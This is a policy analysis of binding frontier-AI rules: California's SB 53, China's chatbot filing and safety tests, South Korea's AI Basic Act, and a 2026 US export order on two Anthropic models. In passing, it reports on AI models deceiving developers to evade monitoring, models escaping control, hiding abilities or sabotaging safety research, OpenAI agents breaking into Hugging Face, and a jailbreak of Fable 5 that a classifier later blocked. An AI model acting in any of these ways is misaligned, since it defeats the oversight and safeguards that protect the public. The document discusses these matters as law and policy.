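SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The text of the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward this total. This partly answers the objection that developers now improve models through later training and not only through larger initial runs. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

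Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
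- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The act also does not cover the risk from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

The duties depend on the size of the developer:

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
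| Transparency report | Basic facts about each new model | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No additional duty |
| Risk from internal use | None | Send the state a summary every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also nothing materially false about compliance with the framework |
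| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | Also an anonymous internal channel |

### What the duties involve

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how the company manages risks from models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The act does not set a minimum standard for any of these subjects.

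A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. A smaller developer's report covers the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which any outside evaluators were involved. Companies can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that many already publish with a new model.

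Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general could then compare it with the public version in a later investigation.

Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Four kinds of event count:

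1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

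The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, since only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone suffers harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no disclosure rule applied when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

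Companies must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they have made of risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and outsiders may not know during that time that it exists. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, however, and the summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule.

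The whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An employee can sue if the company retaliates. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also update anonymous complainants monthly and normally inform their directors of complaints quarterly.

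This protection doesn't cover an engineer who notices a problem but doesn't work on these risks, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the act.

### How a company's promises become enforceable

Under section 22757.12, a large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The company chooses what to promise, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks those promises. A company that promises an outside test before every release commits a breach if it skips one, but a company that promises only to consider outside testing can release a model without any.

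This power to penalise is the main legal difference from the Seoul commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A large developer can weaken its framework at any time without the state's approval, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could, for example, drop a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest developer it can apply to, and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros up to 600 million euros, or 3 per cent. Several violations would cost a developer more than one, but the act does not explain how to count violations when, for instance, a company departs from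 its framework for a month.

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation that led to harm at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For any model that met the bill's $100 million cost test, that cap would have been at least $10 million.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against large developers. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model, yet have too little revenue to count as a large developer. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to. The attorney general might try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally. The start-up's employees could still sue over retaliation.

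### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the act came within six weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both the allegation and OpenAI's denial. No court or agency is known to have ruled on the claim.

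OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

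OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

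Both groups had reason to distrust OpenAI. In 2025 the company had subpoenaed them for their communications about SB 53 or with lawmakers and journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI connected the subpoenas to its lawsuit against Elon Musk, while Calvin, whose group helped draft SB 53, called them intimidation. The argument about Codex rests on documents that OpenAI published, so this history does not affect it.

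The outcome of a lawsuit would probably depend on how the court read OpenAI's framework. The act excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for departing from a framework. If the court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty without removing the violation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the framework before the release, which would have taken very little effort.

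The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the allegation.

### The rest of the first year

Leading developers publish frameworks, but most started before the act required it, and the act's findings describe publication as an existing industry practice. A list of published frameworks would therefore show little about how much the law has changed what companies do. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

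The state has set up the reporting system. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and where members of the public can report incidents. There is no public count of submissions. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will contain only anonymous, combined information.

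By the same date, the attorney general must report on whistleblower complaints, and the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invites the public to comment on all three.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on AI mostly under laws other than SB 53. In February 2026 he said he was building an AI accountability programme while his office investigated sexual images generated by xAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, he opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed the company. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that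 his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, a doctrine covering conduct that harms a community, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). News accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

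A prosecutor has clear reasons to use the older laws. Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its safety duties. The older laws also let him challenge how OpenAI tested its models without first finding a broken promise in its framework.

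### Whether disclosure constrains anyone

Like Brundage, other critics think SB 53 asks too little. When he accused OpenAI of breaking the law, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that it basically asks companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

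ARI, an advocacy group, adds that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has largely matched that expectation. An outside group found the possible breach involving Codex by comparing public documents, and Bonta's inquiry into OpenAI followed an attack that the company had already disclosed.

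The best case for the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act before they understand a risk, but may leave society exposed if they wait. Like Brookings, the report presents disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do, and public bodies can then check their claims.

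According to the report, published on 10 November 2026, California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that the state strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It nonetheless calls SB 53 a critical first step.

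Its contributors had good access to the policy's reasoning, but they were not detached. Some were assessing an approach they had helped create. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and one member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined Cal OES.

Verification is the weakest part of the Carnegie argument. SB 53 gives officials documents to read but no power to test models, and it doesn't provide for routine inspections, so for now California mostly has to trust what developers tell it. Attorney General Bonta can use a subpoena once he suspects a violation. SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on independent auditors that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, may make regular checks easier.

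SB 53 prohibits large developers from ignoring their published frameworks or lying about following them, and it prohibits all frontier developers from punishing safety employees for protected reports. The claim that disclosure constrains nothing is therefore too strong as a description of the law, but it is hard to refute as a description of results. No company is known to have delayed or changed a model because of SB 53, and the state is not known to have collected a penalty under it. By Derja's test, the law has not yet been shown to govern anything. Confidential reports could change that assessment, but the public will not see even a summary of them before January.

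### Whether the law burdens a national industry

The attempts at preemption rest on the opposite criticism, that state rules burden companies that serve the whole country. Several provisions of SB 53 limit this burden. The act displaces new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The Department of Technology must consider federal thresholds when it recommends new definitions. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

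CSIS finds that laws and bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share California's emphasis on published safety frameworks. A company could probably reuse much of the same work in each state, though it would have to track different deadlines and definitions.

There is little sign that SB 53 has hurt the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that AI companies in California had attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most duties under the law. Investors might have put in more without the law, but a requirement to publish documents that most leading developers already wrote is unlikely to have cost much. OpenAI told Fortune in February that it was confident it complied, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law.

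## Binding AI rules in China and South Korea

In China, a company normally has to test a chatbot and file it with the state before offering it to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes companies wait for officials in this way before a release. But the Chinese tests mainly check for banned and offensive content, and as of 4 December 2026 China appears to have no binding rule on catastrophic risk. In South Korea, a safety duty for the most advanced models has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the government said that month that no existing model met the criteria.

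| Question | China's filing rule | South Korea's frontier safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies offering the mainland public generative AI that could influence opinion | Companies whose AI took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets further criteria |
| What must they do? | Assess the service and file it with the internet regulator | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for safety incidents, and report to the science ministry |
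| What does a breach cost? | A warning, an order to correct or a suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Up to 30 million won (about $20,300), after ignoring an order |
| Has anyone enforced it? | Yes, over content | No, because of a grace period |
| Does it still stand? | In force | In force |

### Who has to file in China

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them jointly as an agency regulation. According to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

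Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft would have required every provider to complete an assessment before launching a public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording still covers most general chatbots.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies file the algorithm with the central CAC and, separately, the generative AI service with its provincial office. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler local registration.

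The number of filed generative AI services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, and local registers listed another 955 apps and functions (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*). These are not counts of models or companies (ABC Color, 2026, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*).

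If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

### What the assessment tests

The most detailed account of the assessment is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, so it does not bind companies by itself, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration. A company that ignored it would probably struggle to complete a filing. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described a 2024 predecessor as setting the standard for the Article 17 assessment. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other organisations helped draft the 2025 text.

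A company that follows the standard does four main things:

1. **Check the training data.** It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. **Write test questions.** It prepares at least 2,000, covering 31 listed risks, and updates them at least once a month.
3. **Test the answers.** At least 90 per cent of the sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.
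4. **Test the refusals.** It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

Eight of the 31 risks concern politics and public order, from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation and harm to health. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

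### Content and catastrophic risk

The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or loss of human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably still fail as content that other laws prohibit. But the assessment samples a model's answers to a set of questions, and does not measure what a determined expert could get the model to do. A 90 per cent pass mark may be tolerable for rude remarks, but it would be far too low for instructions for making weapons.

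Because the interim measures exempt research and internal use, a Chinese developer could train a very dangerous model and use it privately without filing anything under them. By contrast, SB 53 and the EU rules both cover some risks from internal use.

Chinese officials do discuss these dangers. In September 2025 the standards committee that listed the 31 risks published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with weapons. The framework is guidance, and a company faces no penalty for disregarding it.

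China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but places no duty on developers. The higher penalties elsewhere in the amendments affect companies more. In the most serious cases, a network operator that fails to remove banned content now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The interim measures rely on this law for many of their penalties, so the amendments also strengthened the rules on content.

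### Labels and human-like services

Two further sets of rules protect users from deception and emotional harm. Since 1 September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn their users. Beijing's regulator told apps already on the market to carry the labels and display the name and filing number of the model they use, according to a notice relayed by Zhitong Finance (2025).

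The other rules, on AI services that imitate a human personality, took effect on 15 July 2026. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) had reported late the previous year that the CAC was planning them. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over when a user mentioned suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. Such a product change, made before any penalty, would satisfy Derja's test for governance.

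### Enforcement in China

Chinese regulators have enforced their AI rules more visibly than the EU or California has. In 2024 the Chongqing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) suspended the text generator on an AI writing website for 15 days because it had produced banned content. In June 2025 the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. Later that year, according to Bird & Bird, it also pursued people who used AI to impersonate others.

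These cases concern content, impersonation and services that skipped the required procedures. There appears to be no public case in which a Chinese regulator stopped a model because it could help build a weapon or because its developer might lose control of it.

### Whether the filing counts as a safety measure

The argument for the filing is that it gives officials a say before a product reaches the public. Apple began releasing Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but completed the Chinese filing only on 8 July 2026. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports that completing the filing was expected to speed up the launch on Chinese iPhones. Apple also needed a Chinese partner, Alibaba, so the filing may explain only part of the delay. Even so, few measures in this inventory have held back a product from such a large company.

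Officials could also extend the system to graver risks fairly easily. Providers already have to explain their training data and algorithms and give technical help during an inspection, and officials could add questions about pathogens or hacking to the assessment without a new law. The growth to 1,245 filed services is some evidence against the claim that any check before release would cripple an AI industry, though a check on dangerous capabilities could take much longer.

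The argument against the assessment is that it was built for a different problem from the one that SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act address. Its political tests are part of China's censorship system, and a model that passes them may be no safer in the sense those laws intend. The checks may also weaken after the filing, because the standard calls only for an in-house assessment after an important model update. The Georgetown University centre that published an English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies compete and replace their models so quickly.

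The Chinese filing requirement is better described as a binding content rule with some safety benefits, because it does not restrict training or test for the most dangerous capabilities. A political motive alone would not disqualify it as a safety measure, since the American chip controls had a military motive and still made it harder for some developers to train dangerous models. The filing requirement does show that a government can make a release wait for its approval and that large companies will comply.

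### South Korea's threshold and safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a statute passed in December 2024. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, said that over 80 per cent of its provisions promote the industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐*. The rest regulate generative AI, "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and transport, and "high-performance" AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* places the duties for high-performance systems in Article 32 and those for high-impact systems in Articles 33 to 35, and notes that one system could fall under both.

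The threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 operations of training compute, as in California. Article 32 requires companies with systems above it to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on what they have done. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the main duties as a risk management plan and measures to protect users. The Korean duty resembles the EU's more than SB 53's because it requires companies to reduce risks.

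The final version of the decree that contains the threshold probably kept the provisions putting the safety duties into operation, although Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says it left them out. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry said in December 2025 it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The ministry was still presenting the threshold as part of the law two days before the decree took effect. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, also treats the safety obligations as in force.

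### Which models the Korean duty reaches

The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the South Korean government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. However, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4 had both already passed 10^26 operations.

The most likely explanation is that compute alone does not decide whether a model qualifies. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥* reports that the ministry also considers a system's design goals and level of risk. The ministry may also be unwilling to rely on outside estimates. In either case, a developer cannot tell from its own compute records whether it has to comply, which removes much of the advantage of a numerical threshold. More models have probably passed 10^26 since January, but the ministry does not appear to have named any that qualify.

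Korean companies have a different complaint about the threshold. At a meeting in parliament before the law took effect, a policy specialist from Startup Alliance argued that cumulative compute is almost impossible to measure for a whole AI system, so the rule should apply to models, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로*. The objection is reasonable because one system may combine several models from different developers.

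The government defends the duty as preparation for more powerful models. Passing a rule early means legislators would not have to start from nothing when such a model arrived. But the duty constrains nobody until the ministry decides that a model qualifies.

### The fine and the grace period

The fine would be a weak deterrent even for a company that qualified. The maximum is 30 million won, about one-fiftieth of SB 53's maximum and about 0.0001 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry would first order a company to comply and could fine it only for ignoring the order. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* describes a failure to label AI output as punishable in itself, but that duty is separate from the one on frontier safety.

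The law makes foreign companies easier to reach by requiring them to appoint a representative in Korea if they pass any one of three thresholds: global revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users there. Cho (2026) reports in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that officials expect this to affect only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI.

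For at least the first year, the ministry is not investigating companies or imposing fines. This grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. As of 4 December 2026, the duties are in force, but a company that breaches them faces no immediate penalty.

The law's first year has mostly been about labels and definitions. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reports that companies had asked for only about ten rulings on whether their AI was high-impact, and that the ministry was rewriting its guidelines on the question. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the public that Korea was in no position to slow down AI development.

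Parliament has amended the law since it took effect, but not to strengthen the frontier duty. Changes in force since July encourage public bodies to consider AI products and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). An amendment passed in October concerns the sharing of training data, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

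On 3 August, ten members of parliament proposed a stronger frontier rule that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that the sponsors consider the present law inadequate for such models. There is no sign that the bill has become law.

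## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

Unlike Chinese companies, which need official approval for most public chatbots, American developers could release a model without it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, disclaimed mandatory licensing in its section on frontier models. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, so the measure counts as revoked.

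### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

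Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told American officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

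The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
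| 12 June | Anthropic receives Commerce's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disables both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

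Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the 12 June letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic assumed that the jailbreak was the reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a second concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The first concern would call for better safeguards and the second for a different list of customers.

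### Why a rule about foreigners closed the service to all

Under US export law's deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Otherwise, an engineer visiting a California laboratory could learn how to make a controlled product and take that knowledge home without anyone needing a licence.

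Commerce imposed the requirement with an is-informed letter, which it can send without issuing a public rule. Its earlier letters to chip companies covered particular buyers or destinations. This one covered all foreign nationals worldwide and models that had not been under any export control before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

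Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

The order let Americans and permanent residents keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If the company had left the service running, it could have violated the order each time a foreigner gained access. Anthropic also had to cut off access for its own foreign employees.

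This explains the shutdown of Fable 5, a mass-market product, better than that of Mythos 5, which had only a few known partners. But those partners also employ foreigners, whom Anthropic would have had to identify. The letter of 26 June solved this problem by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that closing the service to everyone may have served a political purpose.

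### Whether using a model is an export

The order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a control might cover: the model's weights, its answers and any use of it.

The law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology. Customers don't, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control limited to the weights would therefore have affected almost no users, but it would have affected some of the company's researchers, including people it might need to fix the jailbreak.

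Export rules are harder to apply to the models' answers. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could be a tool for cyber attacks. A model that wrote such a tool for a foreigner might have exported that information. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answer, so this theory would not easily justify stopping a foreigner from using Fable 5 to edit an essay. Commerce would have to argue that it could not trust the safeguards to block dangerous answers.

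Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the third possibility, that use of a model is itself an export. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code.
2. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology.
3. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees the answer to a question, but not the weights, the source code or the design of the model.
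4. Commerce has also treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside the export regulations.

The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If a developer can copy a model's abilities from enough answers, giving it access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

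The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The comparison favours Anthropic because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Even if distillation did count as a release, that would more easily justify limits on people who send millions of questions than a ban on every foreigner.

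The legal provisions Commerce chose raise further doubts. One, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses worried him. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The act requires an interagency and public notice process for such technology, and on 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. They also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

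The older, unenforced control on model weights would not have helped Commerce much, because it did not cover access over the internet.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not settle the question. Commerce's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad depends on a similarly broad view of what counts as an export, so a challenge to that rule may yet bring the question before a judge.

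### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic made three promises, which Lutnick listed in a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in the models, to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including those of future models, and to report malicious activity.

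Anthropic's own account, published the same day, is more specific:

- **Early access:** government testers get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security before broad release, along with their safeguards.
- **Information:** Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and gives them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- **Research:** it provides staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work.
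- **Industry standard:** it works with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

These promises would be hard to enforce. The published versions have no deadlines or penalties, and a court could not easily decide whether a company had worked diligently. Commerce could have written enforceable conditions into an export licence, but it removed the licence requirement instead.

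The government's main remedy for a broken promise would be another letter. When Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A company that has lost its best product overnight has a strong reason to avoid a second letter, even if it thinks the first was unlawful. The promises are therefore legally voluntary but backed by a credible threat, which most earlier testing agreements lacked.

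The effect of Anthropic's new classifier is easier to verify than the promises. The classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and Anthropic reports that it stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

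### The limited release of GPT-5.6

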